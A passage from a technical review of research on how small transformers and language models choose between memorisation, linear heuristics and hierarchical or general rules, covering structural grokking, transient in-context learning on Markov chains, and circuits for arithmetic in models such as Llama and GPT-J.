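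The switch was from a heuristic to a rule. Murty and colleagues describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation, as in ordinary grokking, but their networks already handled new sentences of familiar kinds before it happened. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks on the original question-formation data, and every one fell to 0% on the out-of-distribution test once its training loss had levelled off. A network that had only stored sentences would have scored closer to 25%.

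The weight norm doesn't explain this switch in the way it might explain grokking on arithmetic. Murty and colleagues found that the norm grew during training at every depth they examined, but networks of intermediate depth were much more likely to learn the rule than very shallow or very deep ones. A calculation that combines words in a tree also reproduced the internal computations of networks of the best depth more closely than those of networks of other depths.

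Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence of both the heuristic and the rule inside the same network. They switched off some of its 48 attention heads, the units that bring in information from other words, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, the full network scored 30% on the out-of-distribution test. It scored 100% with one selection of heads left on, and 0% with another that still answered ordinary test questions perfectly. From about step 6,000, they could find a selection that followed the heuristic, and from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%, they could also find one that followed the rule. Both remained for most of the rest of training.

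The search for the rule used 100 of the out-of-distribution examples to choose the heads, so it may have assembled the rule from useful parts that did not yet work together. Ahuja and colleagues found that the search fails on untrained networks, but those have no useful parts to assemble. A second experiment is more convincing. When they trained on the 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that only the rule fits, the full network learned the rule within a few thousand steps. In 128 attempts with different search settings, they could not find a selection of heads that followed the heuristic. When they instead added examples that only the heuristic fits, they could not find a selection that followed the rule.

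### Clauses in the middle of a sentence

In half of the 100,000 examples in the original question-formation data, the network has to copy a statement rather than turn it into a question. Some of these statements contain a centre-embedded clause, which separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn sentence. Others are right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Copying a statement doesn't show which auxiliary to move, so the questions stay ambiguous whichever kind of statement the network is trained on.

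Qin and colleagues varied only the copied statements. They trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. No seed learned the hierarchical rule when they removed the copying task or used only right-branching statements, but most did when they used only centre-embedded statements. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 100% in every case.

Copying statements can affect how a network forms questions because the network learns to predict every next word, including the words of the statement. After "My unicorn who doesn't sing", the next auxiliary has to agree with "unicorn", several words back. In a right-branching statement, the subject comes directly before its verb, so the preceding word is enough to predict the verb's form. Qin and colleagues argue that centre-embedded clauses make it useful for the network to track the sentence's structure, and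 that it then uses this structure to form questions.

A comparison of five training objectives by Ahuja and colleagues supports this explanation. Only networks trained to predict every word did well on all the out-of-distribution tests, averaging about 75% on question formation over five seeds. Networks trained to predict only the answer usually did worse, although three out of five seeds learned the rule perfectly in one 12-layer version. Predicting the original statement therefore helps but isn't necessary.

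Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements (about 500 of 50,000) with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements consistently scored 0%, so they had learned the heuristic. With only right-branching statements, the median score was close to 25%. These networks were not led to either general solution, so a network that fails to learn the rule has not necessarily learned the heuristic.

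For tense inflection, the main task can include centre-embedded sentences and remain ambiguous, provided that the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. Using four-layer transformers, Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. At 50%, most succeeded on both.

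In this task, clauses like the one in "The keys that unlock the cabinet", where the main subject is also the subject of the clause, favoured the rule more strongly than clauses like the one in "The keys that the bear uses". For question formation, both types worked equally well. Qin and colleagues call the share of centre-embedded sentences the complexity of the data, but they tested only this construction, in an artificial language with a vocabulary of 72 items.

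### Few sentence structures or many

Complexity differs from data diversity, which Qin and colleagues measure by counting distinct syntax trees. A syntax tree shows how words group into phrases. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one.

To vary diversity separately, they kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements and changed only the number of distinct syntax trees among the statements. They again used 50 seeds for each dataset.

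| Distinct trees | During training | Result on the out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | The network doesn't follow one rule throughout |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Accuracy swings widely |
| 50 or more | Stable | The network follows the hierarchical rule |

The number of statements was the same throughout, so more data can't explain the change. With one tree, all 50,000 statements share a single structure, while with 50 trees, each has 1,000 statements on average.

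Qin and colleagues describe the outcome of training on few trees as memorisation. They tested this by measuring each test sentence's distance from the copied statements, defined as the number of edits needed to turn its tree into the closest tree among them. After training on one tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one, but guessed on sentences with very different trees. After training on five trees, accuracy no longer depended on distance.

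The network's solution resembles a heuristic with narrow coverage. The network had seen the tree only in statements to copy, never in a question, yet it formed correct questions from new sentences with that tree, so this is not memorisation in the sense of storing individual examples.

Diversity also helped networks learn the heuristic. Qin and colleagues kept 99% of the statements right-branching and varied the number of trees within the centre-embedded 1%. The same three regimes appeared, but with many trees the networks learned the linear heuristic. More varied data therefore made networks more likely to learn a general solution, while the share of centre-embedded sentences determined which one they learned.

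The evidence that diversity and complexity are separate influences is incomplete. Right-branching statements allow so little variation in this artificial language that Qin and colleagues could vary only the centre-embedded ones, even when studying the heuristic, so the effect of more variety among simple sentences remains untested.

A calculation by Ahuja and colleagues suggests why diversity counts against memorisation. They used a simpler task, choosing a singular or plural verb, and generated 50,000 sentences from either 12 or 120 sentence types. A sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. They scored each of four hand-written grammars by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the sentence types. Totals closer to zero are better.

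| Grammar | Simplicity + fit, 12 types | Simplicity + fit, 120 types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (the rule) | −169 − 34 = −203 | −367 − 639 = −1,006 |
| Linear (the heuristic) | −190 − 30 = −220 | −619 − 616 = −1,235 |
| List of all sentence types (memory) | −281 − 30 = −311 | −4,567 − 574 = −5,141 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −51 − 121 = −172 | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 |

Increasing the number of types from 12 to 120 makes the simplicity penalty about 16 times as large for the list but only about twice as large for the hierarchical grammar. In the arithmetic tasks, each new example made memorising more demanding, whereas here each new structure does, even though the number of sentences stays the same.

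The networks' behaviour partly matched the calculation. On the out-of-distribution test, they chose the correct main verb almost every time with 120 types, where the hierarchical grammar has the best total. With 12 types, where the grammar without any agreement has the best total, they were right about half the time, as random choice would be.

However, the hierarchical grammar beats the linear one on both datasets, so the calculation doesn't show when a network should prefer the heuristic. Qin and colleagues also object that it doesn't explain why networks learn the rule late or why runs with different seeds reach different solutions. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation and haven't explained the delay. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) lists a quantitative explanation of structural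 grokking as an open direction for its own artificial grammar.

### Runs that do not settle

In the unstable regime, accuracy on the ordinary test stays perfect while out-of-distribution accuracy swings up and down. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change between consecutive tests:

total variation = (1/T) × the sum of |accuracy at test t − accuracy at test t − 1|

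Here T is the number of tests, about 150 in a run of 300,000 steps. A network that rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. One that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6.

They then trained networks on five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements, with the same variety of trees as in the original data. Stable runs always ended at 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. Mixtures dominated by one kind of statement usually produced the corresponding solution, while more balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, the stable runs split between 0% and 100%. A stable network has not necessarily adopted a general solution, however, because networks trained on very few trees are stable without one.

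Runs may be unstable at intermediate accuracy because, when the two solutions are almost equally strong, a small change in the weights can switch the network from one solution to the other on many test sentences at once. The change would barely affect performance on the training questions, because both solutions answer them correctly. The 0% and 100% limits on accuracy are a less likely explanation. They leave less room for swings near those values, but they wouldn't prevent a run from staying at, say, 60%, and no stable run in this experiment did.

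Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to this competition. They think a network learns one of the two general solutions straight away if every statement in the training set favours that solution, and that a delayed switch becomes possible when the set contains statements favouring each. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the coexistence of the heuristic and the rule to the ambiguous questions. The two explanations predict different results for networks trained on ambiguous questions and only centre-embedded statements. A search through the attention heads of these networks should find only the rule if the mixture of statements causes the competition, but should find the heuristic as well if the ambiguity causes it.

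A follow-up study gives some support to the second prediction. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 seeds for each mixture and doubled the training time to 600,000 steps. Even when every copied statement favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks ended at 0%. So the heuristic can be the final solution, not just an early stage, at least within that training time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the statements may not have been varied enough. Two of them also worked on the earlier paper with Qin, so this is not an independent replication.

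They also compared network sizes on a mixture in which 90% of the statements favoured the rule. Three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger network applied one solution more consistently, though not always the correct one. Averaging over seeds hides this split, because eight networks at 100% and two at 0% average 80%.

### What the network contributes

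The same data can lead different architectures to different solutions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify the training strings by checking either that they had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The out-of-distribution strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested.

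One-layer networks never learned to check nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting but made the others more likely to count, so which solution is simpler for a network seems to depend on its architecture.

Some one-layer networks without weight decay showed a third behaviour, classifying out-of-distribution strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This heuristic gets 75% of the training strings right, yet the same networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic remains from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Other one-layer networks appeared to use the same heuristic before switching to counting. A heuristic may therefore still determine a network's answers to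 unfamiliar inputs after it has stopped affecting ordinary test accuracy.

Scoring only the first word of a question can overstate how well a network has learned the rule. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained five-layer transformers with about 200,000 parameters, scored the first word, and also measured how likely each network was to produce the complete correct question. An ordinary transformer usually put the right auxiliary first, but it was more likely to produce the complete question given by the heuristic than the one given by the rule.

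DuSell and Cotterell then replaced part of the transformer's attention with a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested clauses. The best version produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, without any change to the training data. These networks were much smaller than those of Qin and colleagues and were not trained far beyond convergence, so the results don't contradict structural grokking. But they show that a network can produce the right first word without having learned to form the whole question.

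## When a network finds the rule and then memorises

A network can also learn a general rule first and then lose it while training on the same data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy produced this in small transformers that predict sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. The memorising solution stores the processes rather than the sequences, and it predicts the training data better than the general rule does.

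### Four ways to predict the next state

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. A table of transition probabilities describes it completely. Gibson and colleagues used ten states, so each table had 100 entries. They drew K tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of the K chains, chosen at random, and ran for up to 256 states. The network had to predict the next state at every position without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

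Every training step used new sequences, so storing sequences would not have helped. The network had to use the earlier states in the sequence, its context, to work out how the current chain behaved. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to the input without changing its parameters. K measures data diversity, and the test used sequences from chains outside the training set.

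Four solutions are possible. The heuristic counts how often each state has occurred and ignores the order:

probability of state s = (occurrences of s + 1) / (states so far + number of possible states)

The rule counts only what has followed the current state:

probability of s = (times s followed the current state + 1) / (transitions out of the current state + number of possible states)

The other two solutions store all K tables. They estimate how likely each stored chain is to have produced the context, then average the chains' predictions, weighted by those likelihoods. One compares only how often each state appears in the context with each chain's long-run frequencies, and the other compares the transitions between states.

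An invented example with three states, A, B and C, shows the difference. Suppose the network has stored two chains. The first moves forwards (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.8, backwards with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays put. The second swaps the forward and backward probabilities. Both visit all three states equally often. The table gives the predictions for the next state after each of two sequences.

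| Solution | After A B C A B C A | After A B A B A B A |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (state frequencies) | A 0.40, B 0.30, C 0.30 | A 0.50, B 0.40, C 0.10 |
| Rule (transition frequencies) | A 0.20, B 0.60, C 0.20 | A 0.17, B 0.67, C 0.17 |
| Memory, matching state frequencies | A 0.10, B 0.45, C 0.45 | A 0.10, B 0.45, C 0.45 |
| Memory, matching transitions | A 0.10, B 0.80, C 0.10 | A 0.10, B 0.45, C 0.45 |

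The first sequence fits the forward chain. Memory that matches transitions identifies this chain and gives its exact probabilities. The rule's prediction is less certain because it is based on only two transitions out of A. Memory that matches state frequencies can't distinguish the two chains.

The second sequence fits neither stored chain. In it, B has followed A three times and C never has, but both memorising solutions give B and C equal probability.

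On the training chains, memory has a lasting advantage because it needs less context. Picking one chain out of 128 takes seven bits of information, whereas applying the rule requires estimating 100 probabilities from a sequence that visits each state only about 26 times. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, for K = 128, ideal memory that matches transitions came close to its best performance after about 100 states. In the same calculations, the rule needed about 10,000 states to become comparable, far more than the training sequences contain.

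### Three paths through training

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers for up to a million steps, with K ranging from 8 to 1,024, and compared the network's predictions with those of the four ideal solutions. They confirmed an earlier finding by Park and co-authors (2024) that the network almost always behaves like one of the four. It starts with the heuristic at every K, but what it does next depends on K.

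| Number of chains | Order of solutions | Predictions on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Heuristic, memory by state frequencies, memory by transitions | Never good |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Heuristic, rule, memory by transitions | Good for a time, then worse |
| Above about 7,000 | Heuristic, rule | Good from then on |

The middle row is an example of transient generalisation, in which a network gains the ability to handle new tasks and loses it with further training. Singh and co-authors reported the effect in transformers in 2023. The task-diversity threshold is the smallest K at which the network learns the rule at all.

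The network learns the rule abruptly, and above the threshold this takes about the same number of steps whatever the value of K. Memorising takes longer as K rises, because there are more chains to store. Transition memory also replaces the solution before it gradually, so the loss does not change suddenly when the network starts to memorise.

### The circuits behind the four solutions

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues took each connection in turn, replaced its signal with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed.

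The heuristic needs only the first layer, where attention spreads evenly over the context to give the state frequencies. A feedforward block (a small network applied at each position) then turns these frequencies into a prediction. Memory by state frequencies starts with the same average but combines it with the current state to look up a stored table.

The network implements the rule with a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer marks each position with the state that came just before it. The second attends to positions marked with the current state and averages the states found there. In the sequence A B C A B C A, the current state is A and the two positions marked A both contain B, so the circuit predicts B.

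Memory by transitions also begins with attention to the previous state. The first feedforward block then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code, and the second attention layer averages the codes over the whole context. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain. The final feedforward block combines this task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities.

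The code for a pair has to be more than the sum of a code for each state, or the average would lose the order of the states. If it were only the sum, the forward and backward chains in the invented example would have the same task vector. This is why the network needs a feedforward block between the two attention layers. A one-layer version learned neither the rule nor memory by transitions.

Swapping task vectors gives direct evidence for this description. Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains and, while it processed a sequence from one chain, replaced its task vector with one recorded on a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state from the second chain's table.

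### How the rule gets started

The two parts of the induction head are useful only together, like the parts of the modular-addition circuit. One part attends to the previous state, with strength δ, and the other does the matching, with strength β. In a rough calculation, the loss changes only with the product βδ, so the network could improve by making both strengths positive or both negative. Only positive strengths produce the rule, and the calculation doesn't explain why training would favour them.

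Gibson and colleagues found that reason in a much simpler transformer with an unlimited supply of chains. Two weak correlations in the sequences push both strengths upwards from the start:

dβ/dt ≈ I × H / (3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N)

N is the sequence length, H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on how the chains were drawn. With ten states, F is about 0.08. It is positive because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. This tendency leads the network to attend to the previous state, although the finished rule doesn't use it.

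Redrawing one state near the end of every sequence removed that correlation, and δ then grew with the square of time, as the theory predicts, instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts how long the rule takes to form. That prediction held with plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding position, but failed with the encoding used in the main experiments.

Nguyen and Reddy had found a similar accidental hint in their task, in which a network either memorises the labels of items or copies them from a list. A list usually contains a few more of one label than the other, and the item the network must label is slightly more likely to have the more common one. When they made the two labels equally common in every list, far fewer networks learned to copy. So whether a network finds a rule can depend on correlations that have little to do with it.

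### The first threshold is a race

The threshold near K = 94 separates networks that learn the rule from networks that memorise first. Gibson and colleagues think the two solutions take equally long to form at this threshold. As the network shifts weight towards the circuit that currently predicts better, that circuit receives more of the gradient. If its share of the output reaches 90%, it receives nine times as much gradient as the other circuit, other things being equal.

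Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random initial weights. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some learned the rule early, others had not learned it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

They then changed how fast the network learned each solution. To slow the rule, they cut the gradient on attention to the previous state to a tenth without altering the network's output. Memorisation by state frequencies doesn't use this attention, so the change should have had little effect on it. The number of chains needed for the rule to win roughly doubled.

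To speed up memorisation, they told the network which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This second result is harder to interpret because knowing the chain also makes predictions from memory more accurate, as the network no longer has to infer the chain from the context.

The threshold might also arise because the network ends up with whichever solution has the lower loss, the rule or the simpler kind of memory. As K rises, more chains have similar state frequencies, so this kind of memory becomes less accurate, and eventually even its ideal form does worse than the rule. The gradient experiment is evidence against this being the full explanation, because it doubled the threshold without changing how well either solution could perform.

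### The second threshold is an estimate

Above some larger value of K, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep the rule indefinitely. No training run can show this directly, since a network that hasn't memorised yet might do so later. They therefore timed how long the rule lasted at smaller values of K, from its first appearance until the training loss fell below the lowest value that the rule could achieve. The times followed a power law:

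duration of the rule ∝ (K₂ − K)^(−2)

with K₂ at about 7,000. By this formula, and ignoring a small correction in the fit, the rule lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 it would last for ever.

A second estimate comes from the number of chains each network memorised. Beyond about 256 chains, the network memorised a shrinking share of them, and a straight line fitted to the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree only roughly, and both depend on extending a fitted curve. Each time used in the first estimate is a median over just four runs.

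A limit of this size is plausible because the network has only about 90,000 parameters, while 7,000 chains with 90 independent probabilities each have 630,000 probabilities in total. To find out which part of the network imposes the limit, the researchers built a simplified version of the transition-memory circuit. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states hardly changed the threshold. Removing a layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction cut the threshold to about a tenth, and lengthening the task vector raised it roughly exponentially. So the network seems able to recognise more chains than it can store predictions for.

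The two thresholds therefore have different causes. Nguyen and Reddy had argued from their copying task that speed alone sets the threshold, and other researchers had argued that limited capacity sets it. In the Markov-chain experiments, speed determines whether the network learns the rule before memorising, and capacity probably determines whether it keeps the rule.

### Transience as a result of speed or of complexity

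Nguyen and Reddy derived their own threshold from separate timings. Learning to copy takes a time proportional to N, the number of items in the list. They measured how long a separate feedforward network took to memorise K labels and found that the time grew as K^0.7. The network should learn to copy if copying is the faster of the two, which puts the threshold at

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) = N^1.43

The measured exponent in their transformer was 1.41, so doubling the length of the list multiplied the threshold by about 2.7. The feedforward network could memorise every dataset they timed, with up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity can't explain a threshold of about 10,000.

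The same theory explains transience as slow memorisation combined with a penalty on the copying circuit. Once the network can copy, little error remains to drive memorising, but it continues very slowly. Let w be the strength of the copying circuit, m the error that memory alone would leave, and λ the strength of the penalty on w. The loss is then approximately

m × e^(−w) + λw²/2

It is lowest where w × e^w = m/λ. When m is 1,000 times λ, the best w is about 5.2. When memorising has reduced m to a hundredth of λ, the best w is about 0.01, and the network has almost lost the ability to copy.

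Without the penalty, w would keep growing. In their experiments, transience appeared only when they penalised the attention head much more heavily than the feedforward part. Both solutions can fit the training data perfectly in this task, so the unequal penalty determines which one the network ends up using. The Markov-chain network doesn't need such a penalty to end up memorising, because memorising predicts its training data better.

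Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behaviour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that tasks come only from the training set or that they can come from the whole distribution. The memorising hypothesis predicts the training tasks more accurately, but it is more complex because it has to describe each one. Early in training there is too little evidence to justify the extra complexity, so the general solution appears first. As evidence accumulates, the network switches to memorising. The switch happens later when there are more training tasks, because memorising them requires a more complex solution.

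They tested this on three kinds of task: estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far, linear regression, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task. They modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and general solutions. The model had three adjustable numbers and no access to the network's parameters, but it predicted the output almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions not used for the fit. It also predicts that the time before the network loses the rule grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The power law of Gibson and colleagues also grows faster than linearly, so such growth is consistent with both accounts.

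### One solution learned in stages

A third explanation involves no competition between the solutions. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), the general solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. A network that generalises has learned the simple parts of the memorising solution but not yet the complicated parts.

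The experiments used in-context linear regression. Each task is a hidden set of coefficients. The context contains example inputs with slightly noisy answers, and the network has to predict the answer to a new input. The general solution estimates the coefficients from the examples. The memorising solution finds the training tasks that fit the examples and uses their coefficients.

An invented case with a single coefficient, a slope, shows how one can be a simplified form of the other. Suppose that there are only two training tasks, with slopes of +1 and −1. Let S be the sum of each example input times its answer. If the squares of the inputs add up to 4 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the two solutions are:

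general estimate of the slope = S / 4.25

memorising estimate of the slope = tanh(4S)

The function tanh is a smooth step from −1 to +1, so the memorising estimate is close to +1 whenever S is clearly positive. On the training tasks, S is usually near 4 or −4, where the two estimates nearly agree. The best straight-line fit to the training data is exactly S / 4.25, the general solution. A new task with a slope of 0.5 gives an S of about 2, for which the general estimate is 0.47 and the memorising estimate is 1.

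A learner that fits straight lines before curves will therefore generalise first and memorise later, even though its target never changes. Turnbull and Simon derive this order for kernel regression, which uses fixed features, as a network does in lazy training. Kernel regression first learns the average of the training tasks. It next learns terms that depend on the tasks' averages and variances, and together these terms approximate the general solution. Later terms depend on finer details of how the training tasks are distributed, and these move its estimates towards the training tasks themselves.

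On this view, the number of training tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample resembles the full distribution more closely, so a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this with a network whose features stayed almost fixed. They gave it four tasks with three coefficients each, chosen to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network began to learn the general solution after about a million training examples, later generalised almost perfectly, and had not begun to memorise after a billion.

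They also trained 12-layer transformers, which can change their features, on 256 tasks with eight coefficients each. They kept the number of tasks fixed and varied the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are compared with a bell curve. All the networks first approached the general solution. Those trained on ordinary random tasks were the first to memorise. Memorisation came later when the tasks' kurtosis differed from a bell curve's by only 30% of the usual amount, and when the two matched, the network kept generalising until training ended. The ordinary tasks were also lopsided by chance, unlike the other two sets, so comparing those two sets gives cleaner evidence that kurtosis matters.

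### Evidence that separates the explanations

The kurtosis experiment is hard to explain by the number of tasks. Every training set contained 256 tasks, so if each task added the same amount to the time or complexity of memorising, the delay should have been the same for all the sets. The tasks in the altered sets had to come in mirror-image pairs to remove the lopsidedness. This pairing should make the sets easier to describe, and so easier to memorise if only complexity mattered, but the networks memorised them later.

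In the gradient experiment with Markov chains, however, slowing one part of the rule's circuit doubled the number of chains needed for the rule to appear, even though it didn't change the loss or the complexity of either solution. Networks trained on the same 94 chains also reached different solutions depending on their initial weights. A trade-off between loss and complexity alone predicts neither result. The weighted average of Wurgaft and colleagues can still accurately describe what networks do, but the explanation has to include speed.

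If memorising only added detail to the rule, the rule's circuit should survive. In the Markov-chain network, the induction head's matching attention is strong while the network follows the rule and weak once it has memorised, which suggests that memorising replaces the rule. This evidence is incomplete because the researchers traced the memory circuit in a network trained on 32 chains, which had never learned the rule. The two circuits also share their first step, attention to the previous state.

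In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly over the context, which makes an induction head impossible. All four solutions still appeared when the network was wide enough. Their simplified memory circuit also learned the rule when it had enough chains and a long enough task vector. One circuit can therefore both apply the rule and memorise, as the third explanation requires. But when an induction head is available, the network seems to form a separate circuit for the rule.

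Turnbull and Simon's mathematical argument applies only to linear regression, and they do not claim to have shown that other general solutions are simplified forms of memory. For the Markov chains, a race between circuits is the better-supported explanation of whether the rule appears, but why the rule later disappears is less certain. It would be useful to repeat the kurtosis test with Markov chains, choosing K tables whose statistics match those of the full distribution more closely than a random sample would. If the rule then lasted much longer with the same K, the third explanation would apply beyond regression.

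### Whether training prefers the rule

With about 94 to 7,000 Markov chains, the network learns the rule completely and then stops using it. This is a counterexample to Davies and colleagues' assumption that the slow, general pattern is the preferred one. The rule isn't the slow solution in this range either, since memory by transitions comes last.

In the modular division task, the rule and the stored table both get every training answer right, so a secondary advantage such as efficiency can determine which one the network uses. With Markov chains, however, memorising gives a lower training loss than the rule, and gradient descent keeps reducing the loss for as long as the network has room to store more chains.

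The preference in the model of Davies and colleagues should therefore depend on the task and the network, not on whether a solution is general. Training on longer sequences would be one way to test this. Memorisation has an advantage because it needs less context, but according to the calculations for 128 chains, that advantage almost disappears when sequences are about 10,000 states long. Networks trained on sequences of that length should therefore be less likely to switch from the rule to memorisation.

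## Telling the three apart in language models

For modular arithmetic, researchers know the rule, the training pairs and every possible test question, but language models learn from huge collections of text whose relations nobody can list in full. Davies and colleagues wanted a theory to predict how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, so it matters whether anyone can tell their three solutions apart in language models.

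Ordinary test accuracy can't tell the three apart. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and storing all the answers takes about 76,000 bits. At the 3.5 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, about 22,000 parameters would be enough, and the models in the arithmetic experiments below have at least a billion. Many of these sums probably also appear in the training text. A model could therefore get a perfect score by memorising the answers, by applying a general rule, or by using enough heuristics to cover every case.

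Accuracy also depends on how the question is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 2,520 multiplications. The model got 21% right when they were written in symbols, 48% when they were written as word problems and 73% when they were written as Python code.

### What each method can show

Researchers have three better methods, each with its own blind spots.

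| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution test | Which solution decides the answer when the candidates disagree | A solution that nobody thought of, or one that another solution overrides |
| Removing neurons or circuits | Whether the answers depend on those parts | What the parts calculate, and whether others could replace them |
| Comparing checkpoints | When each ability appears during training | Anything that happened before or between the saved checkpoints |

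Out-of-distribution tests work well in grammar experiments because the experimenters write the training set and can make every example ambiguous. If the model were trained on web text, they would first have to find out which examples it had seen.

Removal experiments cannot always tell the three solutions apart, because several different calculations can depend on the same neurons. A simple description can also predict a model's answers without matching how the model produces them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) states that its weighted combination of simple cues explains the models' answers but does not uniquely identify the underlying mechanism.

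### Arithmetic from many partial regularities

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind basic arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token.

To find the circuit, the researchers ran a model on one prompt and replaced the output of a single component with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the model becomes less likely to answer 158, the solution to the first prompt, and more likely to answer 38. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feedforward blocks in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position.

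When Nikankin and colleagues held everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. Their measure is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, so the 96% is not the share of answers it got right. If the right answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25, the ratio is 0.96 even though the model answers wrongly.

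They then repeated the replacements for single neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of 16 layers were enough. Many responded to recognisable patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, an even first number, certain digits, or two identical numbers. Some neurons raised the scores of suitable answers directly, while others passed information about one of the numbers to later layers.

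An automatic test assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly had enough overlap with the prompts that fit the heuristic. The test classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

A few such patterns can single out one answer. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. Suppose a second neuron favours even results, which leaves 16. If a third favours results with a remainder of 3 after division by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a fourth that favours results between 140 and 165 leaves only 158. Real neurons add to the scores of the answers they favour and don't rule any out, but the effect is similar.

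Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, and accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply to it.

They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorised answers is good, because removing part of a lookup table would not selectively damage, say, all the problems with an even first number. The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. Each hidden unit in Nanda and colleagues' network is also a poor guide to the answer on its own, yet together the units carry out modular addition. Removing neurons from such a procedure could cause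 selective damage too.

The models' mistakes don't show whether they use heuristics or an algorithm either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The model therefore had relevant heuristics for the problems it failed, but their combined effect was too weak. An imprecise version of an algorithm could fail in the same way.

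### The same sums on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly mechanism in almost the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They propose that the models represent a number n by n itself, together with the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives nine values, one for position along a line and two for position on each of four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix and argue that the models add numbers by the Clock method, as small transformers do in modular addition.

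For 37 + 85, the circle with T = 100 turns by 0.37 and then 0.85 of a full turn. The total of 1.22 turns ends at the position for 22. The position along the line distinguishes 122 from 22.

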